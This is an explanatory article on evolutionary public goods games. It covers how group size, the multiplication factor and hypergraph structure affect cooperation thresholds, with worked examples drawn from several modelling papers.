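# Group size and higher-order interactions in evolutionary public goods games

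## What is a public goods game, and how does cooperation evolve in one?

A public goods game is a simple model of shared effort. Each member of a group decides whether to pay into a common pot. The pot grows by a fixed factor, and every member gets an equal share, including those who paid nothing. Economists run the game with volunteers and real money, while biologists, physicists and mathematicians use it to study how cooperation can spread in a population where freeloading is profitable. Shank, Kashima and colleagues (2015), in *Dilemma of Dilemmas*, count a clean house, a potluck dinner and a clean environment among the everyday cases, so the group can range from two people to several billion.

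In the standard version of the model, cooperation is harder to sustain in larger groups. But Guo, Meng and Li (2025), in *Evolutionary game dynamics for higher-order interactions*, reported a result on linked groups that they called "not consistent with previous research" in which larger groups always inhibit cooperation. Whether the two findings conflict depends on how groups, evolution and "favoured" cooperation are defined in each model.

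### The pot and the payoffs

Write g for the number of players in the group, n for the number who contribute and c for the cost of a contribution. R is the multiplication factor, the number by which the pot grows before the players share it. Players who contribute are cooperators and the rest are defectors. The pot starts at cn and grows to Rcn, and each of the g players takes Rcn/g. So the payoffs are:

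- cooperator: Rcn/g − c
- defector: Rcn/g

Suppose three players in a group of five cooperate, including Vera, with R = 3 and c = 1. The pot of 3 grows to 9, and everyone gets 1.8. Vera paid 1, so she ends up with 0.8. If she keeps her money instead, the pot of 2 grows to 6 and everyone gets 1.2, which leaves her 0.4 better off. The other four each lose 0.6, or 2.4 in total, so the group is worse off by 2.

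A player who withholds saves c but loses her own share of what the contribution would have produced, Rc/g. She therefore gains c(1 − R/g), here 1 − 3/5 = 0.4, while the group as a whole loses c(R − 1), here 2. Neither amount depends on how many others contribute, because this version of the game is linear, meaning that every contribution adds the same benefit. Some real public goods are nonlinear. Shank and colleagues mention raising funds for a new library, where the money does nothing until it reaches a threshold.

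The game is a dilemma only when R lies between 1 and g. If R is below 1, contributing reduces the group's total payoff. If R is above g, a player gets back more than she put in from her own contribution, so even a selfish player would contribute. Between those limits, each player does best by withholding, whatever the others do, but if all of them withhold, they each earn 0 instead of the c(R − 1) they would earn if all contributed.

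The return per member, r = R/g, is the amount each member, including the contributor, receives per unit contributed. In Vera's group it is 0.6. Since R is the total return to the group per unit, R and r cannot both stay constant when g changes.

In Vera's original group, each defector earns 1 more than she does, which is the full cost of contributing. This gap between defectors and cooperators in the same group is c for any R. It is easy to confuse with the 0.4, which is the difference between Vera's own payoffs from cooperating and defecting. Partly because these two differences are not the same, models in which people copy their groupmates can behave quite differently from models in which people weigh up their own options.

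In laboratory versions, each player usually starts with some money, which defectors keep. In Shank and colleagues' example, two players hold 100 points each and the multiplication factor is 1.6. Each earns 160 if both contribute and 100 if neither does. If only one contributes, the contributor gets 80 and the other gets 180. The starting points add the same 100 to every payoff, so they don't change the dilemma.

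*Evolutionary dynamics of higher-order interactions in social networks* (Alvarez-Rodriguez, Battiston and colleagues, 2021) and *Public goods games on any population structure* (Wang and Su, 2026) use the same payoffs as Guo and colleagues, but the names and letters vary, sometimes confusingly.

| Source | Group size (g) | Multiplication factor (R) | Return per member (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | order, g | enhancement factor, R = b/c | no separate name |
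| Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues | order, g | synergy factor, R | reduced synergy factor, r |
| Wang and Su | group size, G | synergy factor, r | no separate name |
| Shank and colleagues | size, n | multiplier, α | marginal per capita return (MPCR) |

The most confusing symbol is r, which is the multiplication factor in Wang and Su but the return per member in Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues. A threshold of r = 4 in the first paper is therefore on a different scale from a threshold of r = 1 in the second.

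### Copying instead of choosing

In evolutionary game theory, each individual has a strategy, cooperate or defect, and earns payoffs with it, rather than working out its best move as players in classical game theory do. Strategies that earn more spread, through reproduction in biology and through imitation among people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) explains that "evolution" here can also mean change in beliefs and norms over time. The mathematics is much the same in both cases.

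The oldest and simplest version is the replicator dynamics, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978. It assumes a population so large that luck averages out, and also a well-mixed one, in which groups form at random and anyone may meet anyone. The rule is that a strategy's share of the population grows when it earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less, in proportion to the difference. If x is the share of cooperators, and P_C and P_D are the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors, then

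dx/dt = x(1 − x)(P_C − P_D).

The factor x(1 − x) is there because change is slow when either strategy is rare.

Suppose half the population cooperates and everyone plays in random groups of five, again with R = 3 and c = 1. On average, two of a player's four groupmates cooperate. A defector therefore earns 1.2. A cooperator adds a third contribution, so she receives 1.8 but contributes 1, for a net payoff of 0.8. Fitness is the rate at which a strategy reproduces or attracts imitators. Suppose it equals the payoff plus a baseline of 10 that doesn't depend on the game. Cooperators then have fitness 10.8 against an average of 11, and after one generation their share falls from 50% to about 49.1%.

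The gap of 0.4 equals Vera's gain from switching because a cooperator's group always contains one more contributor than it otherwise would, the cooperator herself. The gap is the same for every x, so cooperators decline towards zero from any mixed starting point. This happens whenever R is below g, so if R is fixed, cooperators decline once the group size exceeds it.

### Small populations, luck and weak selection

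Real populations are finite, so chance affects which strategy spreads. Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, point out that even when two types have the same fitness, one eventually takes over. A fitter strategy may die out early by chance, and a less fit one sometimes takes over. Predictions about which strategy will take over a finite population therefore have to be probabilities.

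The usual measure is the fixation probability, the chance that a single cooperator's strategy takes over a population of defectors. If payoffs had no effect on copying, each of the N individuals would have the same chance of having its strategy spread to the whole population, so a lone cooperator would succeed with probability 1/N. Selection favours cooperation when the fixation probability is higher than 1/N. On an uneven network, this probability can depend on where the first cooperator sits, and Wang and Su average over all starting positions.

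In a population of 100, the benchmark 1/N is 1%, so selection favours cooperation if a lone cooperator has a 1.1% chance of taking over, even though it fails almost 99% of the time. The threshold R* is the smallest multiplication factor at which the fixation probability exceeds 1/N.

Some papers define the threshold differently. Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues simulated populations of 1,000 for 10,000 time steps and defined the critical value as the lowest return per member at which any cooperators remained at the end. This threshold concerns the survival of cooperation in a mixed population, not a lone cooperator's chances.

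Most exact results also assume weak selection, meaning that payoffs shift an individual's chance of being copied only slightly. Guo and colleagues set fitness to 1 + δu, where u is the individual's total payoff and δ is small. In their simulations δ is 0.01, so payoffs of 0.8 and 1.8 become fitnesses of 1.008 and 1.018. Wang and Su justify the assumption on the grounds that many things besides the game affect how well an individual does. Weak selection also makes the equations approximately linear and therefore solvable, while no efficient general method exists for stronger selection on arbitrary networks. A threshold derived this way is accurate for weak selection but may be inaccurate when payoffs strongly affect who is copied.

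Under death-birth updating, a randomly chosen individual dies, and its neighbours compete to fill the empty place with probability proportional to their fitness. Nowak and colleagues also interpret this as social learning, in which a randomly chosen person reconsiders their strategy and adopts a neighbour's, more often a successful one. The person's own payoff does not affect the choice.

Suppose the person has two neighbours, a cooperator who earned 0.8 and a defector who earned 1.8. With δ = 0.01, the chance of copying the cooperator is 1.008/2.026, or 49.8%. The game barely biases a single update, so its effect shows only over a great many of them. Guo and colleagues ran five million simulations per setting in populations of 48, where the benchmark is about 2.1%. The choice of copying rule can change the threshold.

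### Groups as links in a network

The term "neighbours" assumes that the population has some structure. An ordinary network consists of nodes, here individuals, and links that each join two of them. An individual's number of neighbours, k, is the number of others they share a link with. This works well for two-player games, but as Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues object, a network of pairs does not specify who belongs to which group in a group game.

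A hypergraph is a network whose links, called hyperedges, can each join more than two individuals. For example, suppose six musicians, A to F, play in three ensembles. A, B and C are a trio, C and D are a duo, and C, D, E and F are a quartet. A drawing of this hypergraph would have six dots and a loop around each ensemble, with the duo's loop inside the quartet's. Each loop is a hyperedge. If each ensemble has its own shared fund for hiring rehearsal rooms, each hyperedge is also a public goods game, and the three games have group sizes of 3, 2 and 4.

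An individual's hyperdegree, d, is the number of groups they belong to. C has hyperdegree 3, D has 2, and the others have 1. C's neighbours are A, B, D, E and F, so k is 5. Adding up C's partners group by group would give 6, because D appears twice. The formula k = d(g − 1) holds only when all groups have the same size, g, and no two people share more than one group.

If C is a cooperator, C pays c into each of the three kitties. Guo and colleagues then add up an individual's payoffs from all their games, whereas Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues, like Wang and Su, average them. When C's turn comes to copy someone, C can copy any of the five neighbours. In the model of Guo and colleagues, people are more likely to copy those with whom they share more groups, so D, who plays with C in both the duo and the quartet, has an advantage over the other four.

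The same ensembles can be drawn as an ordinary network, with a link between every two people who play together. A, B and C become a triangle, which could also stand for three separate duos. The link between C and D doesn't show that they play together without the others. *Networks beyond pairwise interactions* (Battiston, Cencetti and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar toy example to show that the pairs can be worked out from the groups, but not the groups from the pairs.

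A higher-order interaction usually means an interaction of three or more individuals that the model treats as one unit. Definitions of "order" differ. Guo and colleagues, and Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues, define a group's order as its number of members, so a group of three has order 3. Battiston and colleagues subtract one, so the same group has order 2.

Pérez-Reche (2026), in *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems*, uses "higher-order" more strictly, for effects among three or more elements that do not break down into a sum of effects between pairs. He warns that a hypergraph may be a convenient way to draw a system that has no such effects. He treats the public goods game as higher-order by construction, but the payoffs of the linear game do break down into pairs. Vera's contribution of 1 brought 0.6 back to her and 0.6 to each of the four others. Four separate gifts of 0.6,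 at a total cost to her of 0.4, would have had the same effect on everyone's payoff. The hyperedge still determines who receives from whom and how often, but it adds no group effect to the payoffs. The payoffs of a nonlinear game, such as one in which a third contributor adds more than the second did, generally do not break down this way.

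## Why do larger groups cooperate less in the standard model?

The best-known argument about group size comes from the American economist Mancur Olson. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), he asked why people with a common interest so often fail to act on it. He argued that a member who works for the group bears the full burden of that work but receives only a fraction of what it produces, and this fraction usually shrinks as the group grows.

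Suppose a lobbying campaign costs $1 million and wins a tariff worth $8 million to an industry. If the industry has five equal firms, each gains $1.6 million, so any one of them would profit even if it paid for the whole campaign. Olson called such groups "privileged". If the industry has twenty equal firms, each gains only $400,000, so none would pay for the campaign alone, even though the industry would be $7 million better off. The distribution of benefits also matters. If one of the twenty firms stands to receive 30% of the benefit, it gains $2.4 million and has reason to pay for the campaign while the other nineteen pay nothing.

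Olson also thought that large groups cost more to organise. He expected them to act only when something changed the incentives, such as compulsory dues or benefits reserved for contributing members. *Group size effects in social evolution* (Peña and Nöldeke, 2018) notes that economists and political scientists still discuss this problem as the "group-size paradox".

Suppose a good costs C and is worth V to the whole group. If the g members share it equally, a member gains by paying for it alone when V/g > C, or V/C > g. V/C is the multiplication factor R, so Olson's condition is R > g, which is also the condition under which the public goods game stops being a dilemma.

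### The threshold in a well-mixed population

Unlike Olson's firms, which calculate their payoffs, individuals in evolutionary models only copy others. In a large well-mixed population, the condition for cooperation to spread is again R > g, even though a defector always earns more than a cooperator in the same group.

This is because copying depends on average payoffs across the whole population. In random groups, cooperators and defectors have the same number of cooperating partners on average, so their average payoffs differ only by a player's net gain from contributing:

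P_C − P_D = c(R/g − 1).

Suppose individuals interact in pairs, with R = 3, c = 1 and a population that is half cooperators. Two cooperators earn 2 each, and two defectors earn nothing. In a mixed pair, the cooperator earns 0.5 and the defector 1.5. Defectors earn more in every mixed pair, but cooperators average 1.25 across all pairs and defectors only 0.75, because half the cooperators are paired with another cooperator and half the defectors with another defector. Hauert and McAvoy (2024), in *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games*, describe this as an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds within each group reverses when the groups are pooled. With the same R in groups of four, cooperators average 0.25 less than defectors, so defectors spread.

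In a finite population, cooperators have a small additional handicap, because nobody can be her own partner. Suppose i of the N individuals cooperate. A cooperator draws her g − 1 partners from N − 1 others, of whom i − 1 cooperate. A defector also draws from N − 1 others, but i of them cooperate. On average, then, the cooperator has (g − 1)/(N − 1) fewer cooperating partners, and each missing partner costs her Rc/g. The gap becomes

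P_C − P_D = (Rc/g) × (N − g)/(N − 1) − c.

Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations*, reach the same formula by averaging over every possible group composition. The gap is zero at the threshold

R* = g(N − 1)/(N − g).

In a population of 100, a cooperator in a group of 5 has on average only 0.04 fewer cooperating partners than a defector, and the threshold multiplication factor for cooperation is 5.21. In groups of 50, the difference is about half a partner and the threshold is 99, nearly twice the group size.

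| Group size (g) | R* when N = 100 | R* when N = 1,000 | R* in a very large population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.02 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 5 | 5.21 | 5.02 | 5 |
| 10 | 11 | 10.09 | 10 |
| 20 | 24.75 | 20.39 | 20 |
| 50 | 99 | 52.58 | 50 |
| 100 | none | 111 | 100 |

Larger groups raise the threshold, while a larger population lowers it towards g. A similar pattern seems to hold in repeated games. According to *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation*, more players per game worsen the prospects for cooperation, while larger populations tend to make robust cooperation easier to evolve, at least in two-player games.

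The threshold can also be translated into the probability that a lone cooperator's strategy takes over the population. Suppose N = 100, R = 6, c = 1 and the selection strength is 0.01, under the copying rules in Hauert and McAvoy's paper, where anyone can copy anyone. The probability is then about 1.08% in groups of 5 and about 0.61% in groups of 50, compared with a benchmark of 1%.

When groups make up a large part of the population, evolution can favor defection even when contributing is in a player's own interest. With N = 100, g = 50 and R = 60, a player gets back 1.2 for each unit she contributes, so Olson's selfish firm would contribute. But her contribution also gives 1.2 to each of 49 others, who are about half of the individuals she competes with. Cooperators therefore earn 0.39 less than defectors on average, and defection spreads.

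If the whole population is one group, no value of R is high enough for evolution to favour cooperation. Everyone receives an equal share of the pot, so cooperators always earn c less than defectors. Hauert and McAvoy point out that when R is above N, a player who withholds a contribution reduces her own payoff, but reduces everyone else's by more. They call this spite, and evolution still favours it. Guo and colleagues also find an infinite threshold in this case, using death-birth updating.

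### Reciprocity in large groups

In the models so far, players don't respond to what others did before. But people in real groups often meet again, and when the same two people interact repeatedly, the threat of losing the other's help can keep both cooperating. In *The Evolution of Reciprocity in Sizable Groups* (1988), Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson asked whether this could also work in larger groups.

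In a repeated game, players can contribute in the first round and then continue only if enough of the others contributed in the previous round. Powers and Lehmann (2016), in *When is bigger better?*, a review of how group size affects helping, explain that when groups form at random, the only stable rule of this kind is the strictest one, which is to contribute only if all the others did. Under a more tolerant rule, a single defector can collect a share of the pot in every round while the others keep contributing.

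The strict rule has difficulty spreading while it is rare, however. Members can't withhold their contributions from a defector without withholding them from everyone else, so one defector ends cooperation for the whole group. The rule therefore benefits its followers only in groups where every member follows it. If 10% of the population follow it, a follower in a pair has a one in ten chance of being in such a group. The chance is one in 10,000 in a group of five and one in a billion in a group of ten.

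Suppose that R = 3, c = 1 and each group plays ten rounds. Compared with a defector, a follower gives up 1 − 3/g in the first round. If all her groupmates are followers, she then earns 2 in each of the nine remaining rounds, or 18 in total, which a defector would miss. With followers making up a share x of the population, they do better than defectors when

18 × x^(g−1) > 1 − 3/g.

In groups of four, followers of the rule can hold out against defectors once they make up 24% of the population. This threshold rises to 39% in groups of five, 70% in groups of ten and 85% in groups of twenty. A few followers in a large population of defectors will almost certainly die out. Henrich and Boyd (2001) summarised such models as predicting that cooperation is unlikely in groups larger than about ten, unless the members are very closely related.

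This result may depend partly on the all-or-nothing rule rather than on reciprocity in general. In a talk titled *Revisiting 'The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups'*, Masanori Takezawa called the 1988 argument premature. Takezawa replaced the strict rule with one under which members continuously adjust their contributions to the average of the others, and reported that this change significantly altered the results. This may be because one defector in a group of ten would then reduce the others' contributions rather than end them at once. Lee Dugatkin had already found an exception in 1990. Peña and Nöldeke note that in Dugatkin's model of reciprocity, the share of cooperators needed to invade a population of defectors fell as groups grew.

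Powers and Lehmann are more pessimistic about reciprocity, partly for reasons outside these models. They cite an experiment in which people tried to remember whether each of 15 group members had cooperated last time, and got 24% of the answers wrong. Random guesses would be wrong about half the time, so the participants seem to have been guessing for about half the group.

### What "always" could mean

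Guo and colleagues cite no source for the view that larger groups always inhibit cooperation. Earlier in the passage they cite a textbook by Josef Hofbauer and Karl Sigmund, but for the narrower claim that unstructured populations do not facilitate cooperation.

The classic arguments support the claim that larger groups always cooperate less in the linear game, when the population is well mixed and R is fixed. They do not support it for every population structure or every public goods game.

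In the standard game, larger groups always make cooperation harder. The threshold R* rises with group size g for every population size, and cooperators' payoff advantage shrinks even while R is still above R*. With R = 6 and c = 1 in a very large population, cooperators earn 2 more than defectors in pairs and 0.2 more in groups of five, but 0.4 less in groups of ten. This result assumes that R, rather than the return per member, stays fixed as the group grows.

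I'd not lean on this case too heavily as a description of nature, though.

Hauert and McAvoy expect linear public goods to be the exception there, and Powers and Lehmann found it hard to identify any real case where a group's output rises in proportion to its members' total effort.

The classic derivations assume that groups form at random, so they don't cover every population structure. If cooperators tend to meet each other, their handicap of having, on average, (g − 1)/(N − 1) fewer cooperating partners than defectors can become an advantage. According to *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017), cooperators in structured populations can survive at values of R well below g. The standard example is a square grid on which everyone plays in overlapping groups of five with their nearest neighbours.

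A lower threshold doesn't mean that larger groups make cooperation easier, because the threshold could be below g at every group size and still rise with g. Powers and Lehmann expect structure to become less useful as groups grow, because relatedness falls rapidly with group size. Relatedness is the degree to which helpers' groupmates are more likely than average to be helpers too. Guo and colleagues' finding on linked groups concerns structure, since they keep the linear game and change who meets whom.

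Larger groups do not always cooperate less in public goods games, and researchers knew this long before 2025. *Group size effects and critical mass in public goods games* traces the disagreement back to the 1960s. Some scholars expected cooperation to decline with group size insofar as the benefits shrink with more participants. Others replied that the benefits need not shrink, in which case cooperation might increase.

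Powers and Lehmann describe one way this can happen. Bark beetles can overcome a conifer's resin defences only if they attack in large numbers, so an extra beetle achieves almost nothing in a small group but a great deal in a group close to the required size. Each helper's return therefore rises with group size at first, then falls once the benefit levels off and more members share it. Intermediate-sized groups favour helping most, and very large groups are still bad for it.

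Cooperation can depend on the spread of group sizes as well as the average. Fontanari and Santos (2024), in *The dynamics of casual groups can keep free-riders at bay*, studied the snowdrift game, in which everyone benefits if anyone shovels and the shovellers split the work. In groups of a fixed size, the share of cooperators falls towards zero as groups grow. If the effort of shovelling alone is half the benefit of a clear road, large groups settle at about 1.3 shovellers each, whether they have 50 members or 500. But when people join and leave groups freely, and larger groups attract more newcomers, cooperators persist even as the average group size grows without limit. This is because a few enormous groups raise the average, while the most common "group" is still a single person, who must shovel to get any benefit.

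Peña and Nöldeke show that a larger group can both help and harm cooperation in the same game. In one of their examples, contributing costs 1, and every member receives a benefit of 5 if at least three members contribute and nothing otherwise. In groups of five, cooperators die out if they start below 24% of the population, and otherwise settle at 76%. In groups of ten, the threshold is only 11%, but cooperators settle at 36%. When cooperators are rare, a larger group is more likely to contain the two other contributors that make a third worthwhile. When they are common, a larger group is more likely to have three contributors already, so another contribution adds nothing. Where cooperation settles, the average number of cooperators per group is similar, at 3.8 in groups of five and 3.6 in groups of ten.

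Every member of these groups receives 5, regardless of group size. In the standard public goods game the members split the pot, and Peña and Nöldeke find that splitting can weaken or reverse the advantage of larger groups. They compare groups of four and five in which three contributors are again enough, but the members divide a fixed total. With a total of 20, the share of cooperators needed at the start falls from 31% in groups of four to 29% in groups of five. With a total of 14, it rises from 40% to 42%. In both cases, cooperation settles at a lower level in the larger group.

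## Does the answer depend on what is held fixed as the group grows?

Whether a benefit is split among the group or given to everyone in full also matters in the linear game. R and r can't both stay constant as a group grows, so anyone comparing small groups with large ones has to choose which to hold fixed, and that choice often decides the result.

Keeping R constant means that a contributed unit yields the same total however many people share it, so each member's slice gets thinner. Keeping r constant means that every member gets the same slice, so the total grows in proportion to the group. A more general option is to let R grow as a power of group size,

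R = αg^β,

where α sets the scale and β sets how fast R grows. With β = 0, R is always α. With β = 1, r is always α.

Suppose two people play with R = 1.6 and c = 1, and the group then grows to five. Shank and colleagues made this comparison in an experiment, keeping R at 1.6 in some groups of five and r at 0.8 in others. The table adds a case with β = 2. Its values are for a large well-mixed population, where cooperators' average lead over defectors is r − 1.

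| Rule | R in pairs | R in fives | r in fives | Cooperators' lead in pairs | Cooperators' lead in fives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R constant | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.32 | −0.2 | −0.68 |
| r constant | 1.6 | 4 | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| R = 0.4g² | 1.6 | 10 | 2 | −0.2 | +1 |

In this kind of population, the effect of group size on cooperation depends only on the rule for R. In general r = αg^(β−1), so larger groups hurt cooperation when β is below 1, make no difference when it equals 1, and help when it is above 1. With β = 0.5, for example, a group four times the size has twice the R but half the r.

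In simulations, too, group size stops mattering when r = R/g is held constant. Llabrés, Sadekar and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games*, simulated 12,000 well-mixed players in groups of several sizes and plotted the final share of cooperators against R/g. For the linear game, the curves for all group sizes coincided. In small populations this is only approximately true. Dividing the finite-population threshold by g gives r* = (N − 1)/(N − g), which for N = 100 is 1.01 in pairs, 1.04 in groups of five and 1.98 in groups of fifty.

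With constant r, the payoff from full cooperation still grows with group size. In the example, a player gives up 0.2 by contributing at either size, but if everyone contributes, each member earns 0.6 in a pair and 3, five times as much, in a group of five.

The realistic rule depends on the good. R stays roughly constant when members divide something up, such as a catch of fish, while r stays constant when one person's use doesn't reduce anyone else's, as with a street lamp. In *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, the sociologists Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell made a similar distinction in terms of costs. They argued that if a good costs more when more people share it, larger groups act less often. If the cost hardly changes, larger groups should act more often, because they have more resources and are more likely to include a few people with both the means and a strong interest.

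### One simulation, two verdicts

Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues reported in 2021 that larger groups can make cooperation easier on a hypergraph. They put N = 1,000 players on random hypergraphs in which every group had the same size g, from two to five. In the main comparison, they used just enough groups to connect the whole population, about (N/g) ln N. This gives 3,454 groups of two or 1,382 groups of five, and each player belongs to about seven groups on average whatever the group size.

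At each update, the program picks a random player and one of her groups. Everyone in that group plays in all of their own groups and averages the payoffs. The player then copies the strategy of the member with the highest average, with a probability equal to the difference between their averages divided by the largest difference the game allows. In groups of five with r = 0.8, the largest difference is 3.4, so a player who averages 1 when the highest average is 1.7 has a 21% chance of copying. Selection is much stronger here than in weak-selection models, and a player never copies someone with a lower average than hers.

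The lowest r at which any cooperators survived fell steadily as groups grew from two to five. Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that, at a given r, large groups are better for cooperation when the hypergraph is sparse, meaning it contains few of the possible groups.

The condition "at a given r" matters a lot. *Cooperation in Public Goods Games over Uniform Random Hypergraphs with Game Transitions* (Wei, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of hypergraph, number of players and groups, and copying rule. It mainly studied games that switch between a richer and a poorer state, but it also located the threshold for a game that doesn't switch. In groups of three, cooperation failed at r = 0.775 and barely survived at 0.825. In groups of four, it failed at 0.72 and barely survived at 0.77.

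If r is 0.775 at both sizes, cooperation dies out in groups of three and just survives in groups of four. If instead R is 2.7 at both sizes, r is 0.9 in groups of three, where cooperation survives, and 0.675 in groups of four, where it dies out. Both comparisons use the same players, hypergraph and copying rule.

The threshold in r drops by about 7% between groups of three and four. It would have to drop by more than a quarter for the threshold in R to fall as well.

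Other models have the same pattern. *Evolution of Cooperation in the Presence of Higher-Order Interactions* (Burgio, Matamalas and colleagues, 2020) starts with networks of 500 players, some with far more links than others, and replaces triangles of three separate two-player games with single three-player games. The threshold R that cooperators need falls from 0.78 to 0.60 of its well-mixed value, and the paper concludes that group interactions promote cooperation. But the well-mixed value rises from 2 to 3 at the same time, so the threshold itself goes up by about 15%.

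Szolnoki and Perc (2011), in *Group-size effects on the evolution of cooperation in the spatial public goods game*, let groups on a square grid grow to hundreds of players. They too divided R by group size, and they judged large groups clearly better suited to providing public goods when returns are low. By contrast, *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks* (Sheng, McAvoy and colleagues, 2026) derives a threshold for r that doesn't depend on group size, using a weak-selection model with death-birth updating. For the linear game, the threshold is r* = d/(d + 1), where d is the number of groups each player belongs to.

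| Model | Group sizes compared | Threshold in r | Threshold in R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large well-mixed population | 2 and 3 | 1 and 1 | 2 and 3 |
| Sheng and colleagues, seven groups per player | 2 and 3 | 0.875 and 0.875 | 1.75 and 2.63 |
| Burgio and colleagues | 2 and 3 | 0.78 and 0.60 | 1.56 and 1.80 |
| Wei and colleagues | 3 and 4 | about 0.80 and 0.75 | about 2.4 and 3.0 |
| Szolnoki and Perc | 5 and 301 | just over 0.74 and 0.24 | just over 3.7 and 72 |

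The threshold in R rises with group size in every row. Network structure helps cooperators in these models, since every threshold on a network is below the well-mixed one. The help is greater for larger groups in three of the four models, but in none of them is it enough to make up for each member's smaller share of the public good.

### Bubbles of cooperators

Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues' theory treats all players as interchangeable and predicts the standard well-mixed threshold of r = 1 at every group size. The thresholds in their simulations fell below 1 only because the hypergraphs were sparse, and the thresholds rose back towards 1 when the researchers added groups.

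They explain this by locality. A sparse hypergraph has regions that are nearly cut off from the rest, and a bubble of cooperators can survive in one of them. Suppose r = 0.8 in groups of four. Each member of an all-cooperator group earns 2.2, while a defector earns nothing among other defectors and 1.6 with two cooperating groupmates. Cooperators in the bubble therefore earn more than most of the defectors nearby. However, a defector who joins three cooperators earns 2.4, so the bubble lasts only while few defectors get in, and adding groups gives them more ways to do so.

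A second set of simulations supports this explanation. When a few players belonged to very many groups, the threshold moved closer to 1, presumably because these hubs connect otherwise isolated regions. Milder inequality in the number of groups per player did not change the threshold.

It is less clear why larger groups should benefit more from sparseness. Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues point out that the minimum number of groups is a smaller fraction of all possible groups when groups are larger. Among 1,000 players, the 3,454 pairs are 0.7% of the possible pairs, while the 1,382 groups of five are a far smaller fraction of the roughly eight trillion possible. But a player in seven groups of five has about 28 neighbours, compared with about seven for a player in seven pairs. By that measure, the population with larger groups is better mixed, so its threshold should be closer to 1.

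Cooperators inside a bubble earn more in larger groups when r is constant, which may be part of the answer. At r = 0.8, a cooperator surrounded by cooperators earns 0.6 per game in pairs and 3 in groups of five.

A rough calculation shows how much structure would have to help for the threshold in R to fall. Suppose cooperators have, on average, e more cooperating groupmates per game than defectors do. With c = 1, each of those groupmates brings in r, so cooperators lead by r(1 + e) − 1 and the thresholds are

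r* = 1/(1 + e) and R* = g/(1 + e).

Random groups in a large population have e = 0. An r* of 0.8 in groups of three corresponds to e = 0.25. For groups of four to need an R no higher than groups of three do, e would have to reach 0.67, but the threshold in Wei and colleagues' simulations corresponds to about 0.34. These values are only a guide, because the outcome depends on more than averages when players copy the groupmate with the highest payoff.

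Group size also affects how quickly the population settles at the same r. Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues estimate the time as ln(N − 1) × Δ/|1 − r|, where Δ is the largest possible payoff difference. With 1,000 players and r = 0.9, defectors take over in about 69 steps in pairs and about 256 in groups of five. Larger groups take longer because the copying rule divides every payoff difference by Δ, which increases with group size. Real interactions may end before defectors take over in either case, and the larger groups would then still contain more cooperators.

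### Groups of several sizes at once

Most people belong to groups of different sizes. For this case, Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues used R = αg^β and derived the smallest α at which cooperators take over a well-mixed population:

α_c = 1/Σ p_g g^(β−1).

The sum runs over all group sizes, and p_g is the share of a player's memberships that are in groups of size g. Each term g^(β−1) is the return per member without the factor α, so the condition is that the average of r over a player's games equals 1.

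Suppose half of everyone's memberships are in pairs and half in groups of five. With β = 0, α_c is 1/(0.5/2 + 0.5/5) = 2.86. With β = 1 it is 1, and with β = 2 it is 1/(0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 5) = 0.29.

| β | Only pairs | Half and half | Only groups of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (R constant) | 2 | 2.86 | 5 |
| 1 (r constant) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.2 |

Replacing pairs with groups of five raises the threshold in the top row and lowers it in the bottom row. Thresholds can't be compared between rows, because 0.29 is multiplied by g² and 2.86 is not. At the threshold for a half-and-half mix with β = 0, r is 1.43 in pairs and 0.57 in groups of five, so cooperators' gains in pairs make up for their losses in the larger groups. With β = 2 the two values of r swap, and gains in the larger groups make up for losses in pairs.

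Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues define p_g as the share of memberships that are in groups of size g, but in one example they use it as the share of groups. If a population has equal numbers of pairs and groups of five, the groups of five account for five of every seven memberships. The threshold for constant R is then 3.5, not the 2.86 that the share of groups would give. The value 3.5 is the average group size, which matches the general rule that Burgio and colleagues derived for constant R. Llabrés and colleagues studied mixtures of pairs and groups of three. Their threshold of 6/(3 − θ), where θ is the share of three-player games, matches the formula when p_g is the share of memberships.

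Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues tested the formula on 35 mixtures of group sizes from two to five, with β from 0 to 3. The formula slightly overestimated the threshold on sparse hypergraphs and otherwise agreed well with the simulations.

If the average return is the same, it doesn't matter which groups have the high R in a well-mixed population, but it does on a network. Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2022), in *Group-size dependent synergy in heterogeneous populations*, simulated random networks of about 5,000 players, where each player forms a group with her neighbours and groups have seven members on average. R grew with group size up to eleven members and then levelled off. A group of six had a quarter of the full R in the steepest version and 71% in the gentlest.

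This change alone would have handicapped the smaller groups, so Lee and colleagues raised the full R until its average over all groups matched that of a uniform model, where every group had the same R. Cooperation was still higher than in the uniform model in all three versions. In the steepest version, cooperators survived at an average R little more than half of what they needed in the uniform model.

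With a uniform R, the smallest groups were the most cooperative, but when R grew with group size, the largest were. Lee and colleagues argue that the extra return goes to the groups where cooperation is hardest to sustain, while small groups can sustain it with a lower return. When they gave the smaller groups the higher R instead, cooperation rose slightly at low average R and fell at high average R. On networks with hubs, larger groups were already more cooperative under a uniform R, and giving them a higher R raised cooperation less.

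### Estimating R from physics papers

All of these models require a choice of how R depends on group size. Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues think β above 1 is the most likely case in practice, partly because papers with more authors tend to attract more citations. They also tried to measure the relationship, using 577,886 papers published in thirteen American Physical Society journals between 1904 and 2015. They treat each paper as a group and its authors as the players. A cooperator is an author who does at least a fair share of the work, and all authors get equal credit.

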